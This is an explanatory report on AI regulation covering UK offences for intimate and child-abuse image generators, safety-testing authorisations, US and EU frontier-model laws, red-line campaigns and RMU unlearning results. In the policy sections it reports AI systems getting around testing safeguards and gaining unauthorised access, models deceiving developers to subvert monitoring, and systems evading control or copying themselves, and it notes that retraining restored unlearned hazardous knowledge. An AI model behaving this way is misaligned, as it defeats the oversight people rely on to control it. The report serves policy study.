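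National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, are the main enforcers of the ban itself. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). During the negotiations, all the EU institutions supported central oversight of systems whose provider built the underlying general-purpose model, A&O Shearman reported. That would suit a product like Grok, because one team of specialists could test its safeguards instead of 27 countries doing so separately.

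## The UK offences of making or supplying image generators

A company that breaks the EU's nudification ban faces a fine, whereas in the UK a person who makes or supplies an image generator could go to prison under two offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 72 concerns tools for making child sexual abuse images, and section 99 concerns tools for making "purported intimate images". The statutory definition, as reproduced by the law firm Mills & Reeve, covers images that look like a photograph or film of a person who appears to be an adult in an intimate state.

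| | Section 99 | Section 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | The same acts, and possession |
| Which tools | Those that a reasonable person would consider to be "for use as" a generator of the images | Those "made or adapted for use" in creating the images |
| Defence based on safeguards | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent | None |
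| Longest prison sentence | Three years | Five years |
| Where it applies | England and Wales | England and Wales, with matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland |
| In force | Since 29 June 2026 | Apparently not yet |

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* comes into force only on a date that ministers appoint, under the default rule in section 255. They had not appointed one by August 2026, and there is no sign that they have since.

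Both offences are purpose bans. The corresponding use ban for images of adults came first. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* made it a crime from 6 February 2026 to create such an image without the person's consent, or to request one. A man who uses an image generator at home to undress a colleague in a photograph therefore commits an offence in England, although the EU's ban would not cover him.

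### What a reasonable person would consider

Under section 99, a jury asks what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, "having regard to all the circumstances", and doesn't have to decide what the developer privately wanted. The circumstances could include the app's name, sample pictures, on-screen buttons and training data, and the websites that advertised it. A developer who sincerely believes an undressing app has an innocent purpose could still be guilty if no reasonable person would agree.

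This avoids the main weakness of the Texas test. Section 99 also doesn't contain the word "sole" or "primary", so a second, innocent purpose doesn't automatically prevent liability.

Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence covers all intimate image generators, whether or not people use them for consensual images. It therefore covers an app that lets adult performers make new nude pictures of themselves, and the app's supplier has to rely on the defence of having taken all reasonable steps. It probably doesn't cover a generator that can only depict invented people, because the image has to appear to be of "the person".

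The offence applies to a "thing", which includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. Downloadable model parameters seem to count, so a developer would gain little from the argument it might make in the EU, that it had supplied a model and not a system. A small file that adapts someone else's model to undress people in images would also count, since the offence covers things that *facilitate* the creation of the images.

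A website that stores such a file for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it or disables access to it on finding out. This offence therefore gives model-sharing sites a strong reason to act on reports but little reason to search for the files themselves.

### When a general image model is covered

The government has described section 99 inconsistently. Its overarching factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* refers to a tool that "can generate" purported intimate images, which would be a capability ban. The statute uses the narrower phrase "for use as", and a court has to apply the statute.

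Suppose a company sells an image editor for holiday photographs and product pictures and blocks requests for nudity, but a few users get past the block. A reasonable person would hardly conclude that the company supplies the editor for use as a generator of intimate images, even though it can serve as one, so the company probably doesn't need a defence.

Suppose the same company removes the block, sees that half of its new subscribers are undressing people in photographs, and starts charging extra for those edits, while still advertising the editor only for holiday photographs. A prosecutor would have a good case, because the circumstances now include the company's knowledge of this use and its income from it. The company also supplies its service anew every day, so the editor could become unlawful without any change to the underlying model.

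The hardest cases are general products with one suspicious feature. If an image editor with fifty tools has a button marked "remove clothing", the company could argue that the jury should consider the editor as a whole. The prosecutor could reply that the button is a program, so it counts as a "thing" on its own. The prosecutor's argument seems better, because otherwise a developer could make a nudifier lawful by adding a crop tool and colour filters.

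Section 99 does not clearly cover a general product whose supplier is merely careless. Grok's picture-editing feature would have been a close case in January 2026, since it had many ordinary uses but the results of its misuse were publicly visible all over X. The EU's condition on safeguards deals with such products more directly.

On 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence took effect, the Home Office published ten pages of guidance for police forces, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory, so the courts will decide how section 99 applies to a general model.

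### Who has to prove that the safeguards were good enough

The prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant made, adapted, supplied or offered the tool, and that a reasonable person would consider it to be for generating these images. It doesn't have to prove that the defendant intended or knew anything about the images, so the government calls this a strict liability offence.

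The defendant then has a defence if they *prove* that they "took all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to make the images without consent. In English law, a defendant with this kind of burden normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, but the word "all" is demanding. Suppose the app for adult performers compares each uploaded face with the user's identity card, but its staff take three weeks to answer complaints from people whose pictures someone else uploaded. The identity check was a reasonable step, but answering complaints sooner would have been another.

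The government defended this arrangement in a human rights memorandum, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). It argued that the presumption of innocence, which is part of the right to a fair trial, does not forbid strict liability or rules that make a defendant prove a defence, as long as the overall burden stays with the prosecution. It also argued that the defendant is the one who knows which steps they took. The government thought that requiring prosecutors to prove the absence of reasonable steps would significantly limit their ability to bring cases.

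The argument is convincing for a dedicated nudify app, whose developer can expect to be prosecuted. It is weaker for a general product near the boundary. Its developer can't be sure what a jury will think the product is for, may then have to prove that it had every reasonable safeguard, and could face up to three years in prison. Directors and managers have a little more protection, because they are personally liable for a company's offence only if they consented to or connived in it.

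The burden of proof also affects how easily anyone can check compliance. A company that might have to defend itself has a reason to test its filters regularly, record the results and log how it handled each complaint. Outsiders can't easily reconstruct such records later. Under the EU's rule, by contrast, the regulator has to show that the safeguards fall short.

Developers of open-weight models would find the defence harder to use, because they cannot monitor users or block accounts. If a developer left sexual images in the training data, a jury might decide that keeping the model off the internet would have been a reasonable step.

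### Models adapted to produce child abuse images

Section 72 responds to a trade in altered models. According to the government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take ordinary image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered one webpage linking to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Before section 72, it was a crime to create or possess such images but not to possess a model built to make them.

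Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it illegal to possess a model "made or adapted" to create abuse images, even if its owner has not yet made any. The offence depends on the model's history, not just on what it can produce. For example, a popular general model could produce abuse images if someone got around its safeguards. A tester might get similar pictures from a copy that had been further trained on abuse images, but only the copy was "made or adapted" for that use. The government accordingly promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

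Evidence for a prosecution would often come from outside the model, such as a folder of training images on the same computer, a file name, a seller's description or a payment. Police could also run the model, and section 72 has a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

Taking reasonable steps is not a defence, presumably because no safeguard could make it acceptable to build a tool for this purpose. Someone who possesses or supplies such a model has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A possessor also has a defence if they received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The person who made or adapted the model cannot use either defence.

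In March 2026 the House of Lords considered Amendment 209, which would have applied to general-purpose products (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026). Providers of online services, including large language models, would have had to assess how likely people were to use their service to create abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it. Providers already under the Online Safety Act would have reported to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and agreed steps to reduce the risk within 14 days. Others would have reported to the National Crime Agency.

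Section 72 was enacted without the amendment, which set no minimum level of risk. Almost any capable image generator carries some risk, so Ofcom might have received a report from nearly every provider. Parliament did give the Technology Secretary a power to bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act and require them to reduce the risk of illegal AI-generated content. Ministers could use this power to create a safeguard condition for general products.

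### Why testing a model can be a crime

Amendment 209 would also have run into a practical problem, because the obvious way to test whether a product can make abuse images is to ask it for one. If the safeguards fail, the tester has created illegal material, and the law made no general exception for people who did this to improve safety. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) describes the same risk for testers who produce criminal images inadvertently.

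The Home Office acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

A cautious developer can still lawfully check whether the product refuses a request, stopping before the model generates anything, or search the training data for material that should not be there. The refusal check shows whether the outer filter works, but not what the model would produce for someone who got past it. For intimate images of adults, the developer can test with consenting volunteers, but this won't show whether a filter meant specifically to protect celebrities works.

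The bill originally had a narrow power to authorise tests for child abuse images, which the government replaced with a broader one in November 2025. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that the new version also covers extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming children. The power is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026.

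### Who may test, and under what conditions

Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences. It covers testing to find out whether someone may have *made or adapted* a technology to create prohibited material, or whether anyone may *use* it to do so. The first purpose matches the question in section 72. The second concerns capability, which Parliament had not banned but wanted testers to be able to check.

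The statute doesn't name any testers. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the Home Office memorandum adds that ministers could authorise officials in their own departments. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences to the two generator offences for work within their functions.

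In the House of Lords the government promised "rigorous conditions" for testers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The regulations may:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, or let the Secretary of State set them case by case;
- allow the Secretary of State to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation;
- make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions;
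- charge testers fees to cover the government's costs.

A planned group was to draw up the detailed conditions. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the group would look at how to protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and support researchers, who may find the work distressing. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not vote on who receives an authorisation.

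Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet. Until they do, section 111 gives a developer or charity no defence, and the legal risk that the Home Office described in 2025 remains.

The list of offences in section 112 also has a gap. It includes the section 72 offence and the offence of creating an intimate image of an adult, but not the section 99 offence of making or supplying a generator. This will rarely affect someone who only types requests into a finished product, but it could affect a tester who trains a model further to see how easily it becomes a nudifier, because the tester has then adapted the model. A reasonable person might well conclude that the adapted model was for research and not "for use as" a generator, and the tester could also argue that the work was meant to prevent crime, though a careful lawyer would prefer a clear defence to either argument.

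The gap may be an accident, since the government wrote the list in November 2025 and proposed the section 99 offence three months later. The Home Office had anticipated this kind of oversight, and ministers can add offences to the list by regulations.

### The cost of a ban that few people may check

A purpose ban like section 72 can work reasonably well without much testing, because police can often prove what a model was for from its training data and its seller's messages. A capability ban would depend far more on testing. If Parliament had banned any model able to produce abuse images, every developer would have needed to know whether its model could do so, but almost none could lawfully have tested it. A safeguard condition has the same problem, because measuring how often a filter fails will sometimes produce the images it is supposed to block. Any legislature that wants a capability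 ban or a safeguard condition for illegal images should authorise testers by the day the rule takes effect.

Authorisation also has drawbacks. Ministers choose who may test, so a researcher they turn down cannot lawfully repeat an experiment that a developer describes as reassuring. Authorised testers cannot publish the images that support their conclusions. Section 111 permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that would rather not know the results can choose not to apply. When the government announced the plan, some campaigners argued that more was needed, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

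A general exemption for anyone who claims to be testing would be worse, because offenders would claim it too. The regulations could still reduce reliance on developers' own results if ministers authorised some testers with no financial tie to the companies and required every tester to report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Those figures can be published even when the images have to be withheld.

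## Laws and proposals that act on dangerous capabilities themselves

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that give developers of the most powerful models duties before anyone misuses them, and two international campaigns are calling for outright bans. They want to act early because punishment after the fact is much less useful against an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid than against nudified pictures. Someone who makes such pictures harms his victims one at a time, and the police can stop him before he makes many more.

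### Models, uses or companies

The case for rules about capability is strongest where one use could kill a great many people. A use ban works by deterring people and stopping repeat offenders. It will do little to deter someone who wants mass casualties and expects to die, and convicting him afterwards does not stop a disease he has released. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns of harms that are "widespread, irreversible, and destabilising".

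Timing matters more for open-weight models. A developer cannot recall a model's weights (its parameters) after publishing them, so the last good opportunity to prevent misuse is before release.

A use ban also depends on there being a user to punish. In September 2026, leaders of about twenty countries wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. If a model does this without being asked, the law can act only on the developer.

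The opposing view is that a model is a general tool and the law should punish its misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They give the example of a model that writes a persuasive email but has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. They think it makes more sense to defend against phishing elsewhere, for instance with email filters. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a related argument in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which rejected an AI safety bill. He called for "severe consequences for bad actors" and rules that consider where a system operates.

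Whether to ban a capability or only its misuse seems to depend on the harm. The skills that make a chatbot manipulative also make it a good tutor, and a manipulative salesman harms one customer at a time, so punishing misuse is reasonable. Few people need detailed help with making a virus more contagious, and punishment would come too late. A rule against that ability would deprive society of much less, provided developers can remove or guard it without damaging the rest of the model. Experiments on unlearning and filters can test whether this is possible. Hacking is harder to classify because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software.

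A third option is to regulate the company, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Companies make many dangerous decisions before they release anything, such as how to guard a model's weights and what to let the model do internally. A regulator can also identify a handful of large companies more easily than it can classify thousands of models. But this approach would miss a small company with a dangerous model, and the law would still have to specify what the large companies must do.

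### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and, as The Hill reported, cost over $100 million to train. Developers' duties before training would have included having a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

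The bill would also have forbidden releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties. This was closer to requiring safeguards than to banning a capability, because a developer could have released the model after reducing the risk with safeguards. Reducing the risk would have been harder for developers of open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

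Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he had two main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, so the public could get a false sense of security.
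- It ignored whether a system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions", he wrote, if a large system performs them.

These objections point to different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should test for the dangerous ability regardless of size. The law should instead regulate uses if the setting matters most. But regulating by setting would do little about the harms the bill was meant to prevent, because someone who designs a pathogen with a chatbot at home is not deploying AI in a "high-risk environment" in any ordinary sense.

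In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi didn't believe that Newsom really found the bill too narrow, and pointed to heavy lobbying. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, warned in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats might emerge quickly. He called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

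Exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047, California enacted SB 53, another bill from state senator Scott Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom had criticised but dropped the ban on risky releases. Its text (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) closely resembles the final version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

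Both laws call a general model above the threshold a *frontier model*. Most of the duties fall on *large frontier developers*, those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that only about five to eight companies meet California's definition. Capability test results don't affect whether the laws apply, so a model below the threshold is exempt even if tests show that it can help build a biological weapon.

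Capability becomes relevant at the next step. A large developer has to publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", and what it does about them. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
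- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Most manipulation falls outside this definition, so Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation remains largely voluntary under these laws.

Each company chooses its own thresholds but must comply with the framework it publishes. In New York, a company that doesn't comply can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a framework rules out releasing models above some threshold, the law makes that promise enforceable. Many companies already had such documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published safety policies and finds that all the policies in METR's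 original 2024 review used capability thresholds.

The weakness is that a company can choose a lax threshold or relax a strict one. If it changes its framework materially, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California also abandoned a plan to require independent audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An outsider can easily check that a framework exists, but not whether the company tested its models thoroughly enough to know when they crossed a threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which a senator proposed in May, would set minimum standards for frameworks.

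New York came closer to restricting releases. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it, and signed the amended version in March 2026.

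The final Act forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contact people, so having a very dangerous model does not stop a company from filing one.

Both laws require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most types of reportable incident involve actual harm, but a developer must also report when a model deceives it to subvert monitoring or controls, even if nobody was hurt. This applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

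Computing power is a poor measure of danger, and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capability thresholds "a better proxy for risk than compute thresholds". But a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, whereas it can only test a model's abilities once there is something to test. It therefore makes sense to use computing power to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what happens next. This will work only while the dangerous models are also the ones trained with the most computing power. According to SB 53, models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and the law requires annual recommendations on whether to update its definitions.

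Federal politics could matter more than any of these details. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The draft bills in Congress that threaten the Texas Act could also affect these laws.

### The EU rules on "high-impact capabilities"

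The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. This definition compares a model with other models and doesn't name any dangerous ability. A model could in principle meet it without being much use to a terrorist, and an older model could stop meeting it while remaining just as dangerous.

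As enacted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model lacks such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. So in the EU, unlike in California or New York, evidence about capability can override the presumption based on computing power.

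The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-weight models are not exempt. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not ban the release of models with particular capabilities. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would do little once people had downloaded the weights.

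The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory defines levels of risk, largely by what a model can do, and decides in advance which levels are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the signatory must not release the model until it has reduced the risk. The signatory makes the initial judgment about whether the risk is acceptable, but must explain it to the Commission's AI Office.

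The chapter covers manipulation at an earlier stage than Article 5 does. A provider must examine whether its model could help someone manipulate large populations, even if no product built on the model is likely to do so.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it forbid release? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training compute and cost | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | Training compute, plus revenue for most duties | No: it requires assessment, disclosure and reporting |
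| RAISE Act, as first passed | Training compute and cost | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, final version | Training compute, plus revenue for most duties | Only if a large developer has no current disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | High-impact capabilities, presumed from training compute | Not automatically, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
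| EU Code of Practice | Signing the Code and providing a model with systemic risk | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

None of these laws bans a capability outright. The campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, wants governments to adopt such bans. The Call asks for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

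The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, but it gives examples of two kinds, AI uses and AI behaviours. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) makes a similar distinction between harmful uses by people and harmful autonomous behaviour by systems. The campaign, however, explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is a definition of capability. Only a ban on the capability would prohibit a model that could copy itself to another server but never did.

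The table sorts the examples by their actual wording and adds the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence.

| Proposed prohibition | What it targets |
|---|---|
| Delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI | Use |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use |
| Systems that make users believe they are human | Behaviour |
| Producing child abuse images, or facilitating hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | Use and behaviour |
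| Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | Capability and use together |
| Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability, with a condition on release |
| Deploying systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction | Capability or behaviour, depending on the meaning of "facilitate" |
| Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Capability |
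| Systems that nobody can switch off immediately after losing control of them | A missing safeguard |
| Superintelligence | Capability |

The red line on persuasion shows how quickly a capability test can become obsolete. AI models were already more persuasive than elite debaters in the 2026 experiments on persuasion, so leading models today would meet the first half of the test. Only the second half, which requires someone to use the system to manipulate large populations, would still separate lawful from unlawful cases, which makes the red line a use ban in practice.

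The red line on weapons of mass destruction should define more clearly how much help counts. A chatbot that teaches undergraduate chemistry could help someone slightly in making a chemical weapon. The California and New York laws handle this better because they use expert-level assistance as the standard and exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form. The campaign expects scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions, and notes that the OPCW began listing possible misuses of AI for chemical weapons in a March 2026 report.

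### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised the other proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It launched on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably.

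The first signatories were politically diverse. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). More than 70,000 people have signed the statement.

This is the purest capability ban among the proposals. It would apply regardless of the system's intended purpose, actual use or safeguards. It is deliberately broad because the signatories' worries include losing control of the system, after which it might be impossible to punish a user or patch a filter.

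The main difficulty is knowing when a developer is about to break the ban. Inspectors could test a finished system, but the ban proposed in the statement is meant to stop companies from building one. Inspectors would need to measure something earlier, such as the computing power used in a training run or how well smaller versions perform. Each would be a proxy, with the same problem that Newsom identified in SB 1047. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

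In September 2026, some of the groups behind the red-lines campaign called for a limit that would apply earlier. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, until it can be done safely. It argues that because AI companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", governments should turn those limits into a common threshold that independent auditors verify. The auditors would choose the scope of their tests and publish their own findings.

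### What governments had done by late 2026

Before these campaigns, governments had already agreed to a few limits on uses of AI, which a state can accept without giving up any model. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

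The red-lines campaign held workshops with diplomats and researchers, who repeatedly raised six concerns, from biological weapons to children's safety. Governments came closest to adopting the campaign's programme with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also proposes exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

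Under that proposal, a dangerous test result would lead to a meeting. The statement does not ban any capability, specify a threshold or commit its signatories to a treaty. When it appeared, the US, China, the UK, Japan and India had not signed, although the British prime minister wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Two days later, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government among the supporters.

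The heads of major AI companies asked the UN for regulation the same week. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Responding for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation needed practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

The US remained opposed to global controls, while China did not object to international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). A treaty without the US would leave out several of the companies most likely to reach a dangerous threshold first. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards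 within a year*, 2026). A framework finished at the end of that period would come almost a year after the deadline in the Global Call.

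## Unlearning: attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model

Suppose a company finds that its newly trained model gives expert answers about making a virus more contagious. Under a capability ban, the company could abandon the model, train a new one without the relevant texts, or remove the knowledge from the finished model. The last option, called unlearning, is usually by far the cheapest. If unlearning worked reliably, it would answer the objection that capability bans also keep harmless skills off the market.

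Unlearning began as a way to delete particular people's data from a model without retraining it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole fields of dangerous knowledge. It introduced a test for such knowledge and a method for removing it, and many later experiments use one or both.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test has roughly 4,000 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Questions about actual weapons could have helped attackers, so experts wrote questions about related knowledge instead. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The model they tested had similar scores on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because an attacker also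 needs help with planning and practical work, and multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model can give that help.

### How RMU works

The method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous texts and normal ones for other texts. The hazardous texts, or *forget set*, are biology papers and hacking material from the code-sharing site GitHub. The other texts, or *retain set*, come from Wikipedia.

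RMU first picks a random direction, *u*, which stays fixed. It then adjusts the model's weights to make two error scores as small as possible:

- **Forget loss:** the average of ‖a′ − c·u‖² over the words in the forget set.
- **Retain loss:** the average of ‖a′ − a‖² over the words in the retain set.

Here *a′* denotes the activations of the model being changed at one chosen layer, and *a* denotes the original model's activations at the same layer. The number *c* sets how far RMU pushes the activations along *u*, and the double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance. The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, so a larger α puts more weight on preserving everything else.

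The forget loss is lowest when every hazardous word produces the same large, meaningless list of numbers, which later layers cannot turn into an answer. The retain loss penalizes any change in how the model processes a Wikipedia article. Li and colleagues needed to change only three layers.

### What RMU removed, and what else it damaged

The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after RMU. Guessing would give 25%.

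| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr-7B lost about five-sixths of its lead over guessing in biology. Its average on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one point, but its scores in related subjects fell much further. Its score on ordinary virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, making it useless to a medical student revising the subject, and its score on computer security dropped from 65% to 45%. One likely reason is that a retain set of general Wikipedia articles contains little information about which parts of biology RMU should preserve.

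RMU can also damage useful knowledge when the knowledge being removed has nothing to do with weapons. When Li and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, the model's score on jurisprudence, a subject they wanted it to retain, fell from 71.3% to 37%. Removing physics did much less harm to mathematics. The damage therefore depends heavily on how closely the unwanted knowledge is connected to useful knowledge.

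Li and colleagues suggest that a company could give the public the unlearned model and let approved virologists and security researchers use the original. A safeguard condition could allow this arrangement, but a strict capability ban would not, because the original model would still exist and the company would still supply it.

### Hidden or gone?

The first tests of RMU's durability were encouraging. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the unlearned models' activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for inputs that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but had still not succeeded after 2,500 on the unlearned one. However, further training on hacking texts restored the cybersecurity score of another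 unlearned model, Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that companies run on their own servers, and they warned that it did not solve the problem of retraining for open-weight models.

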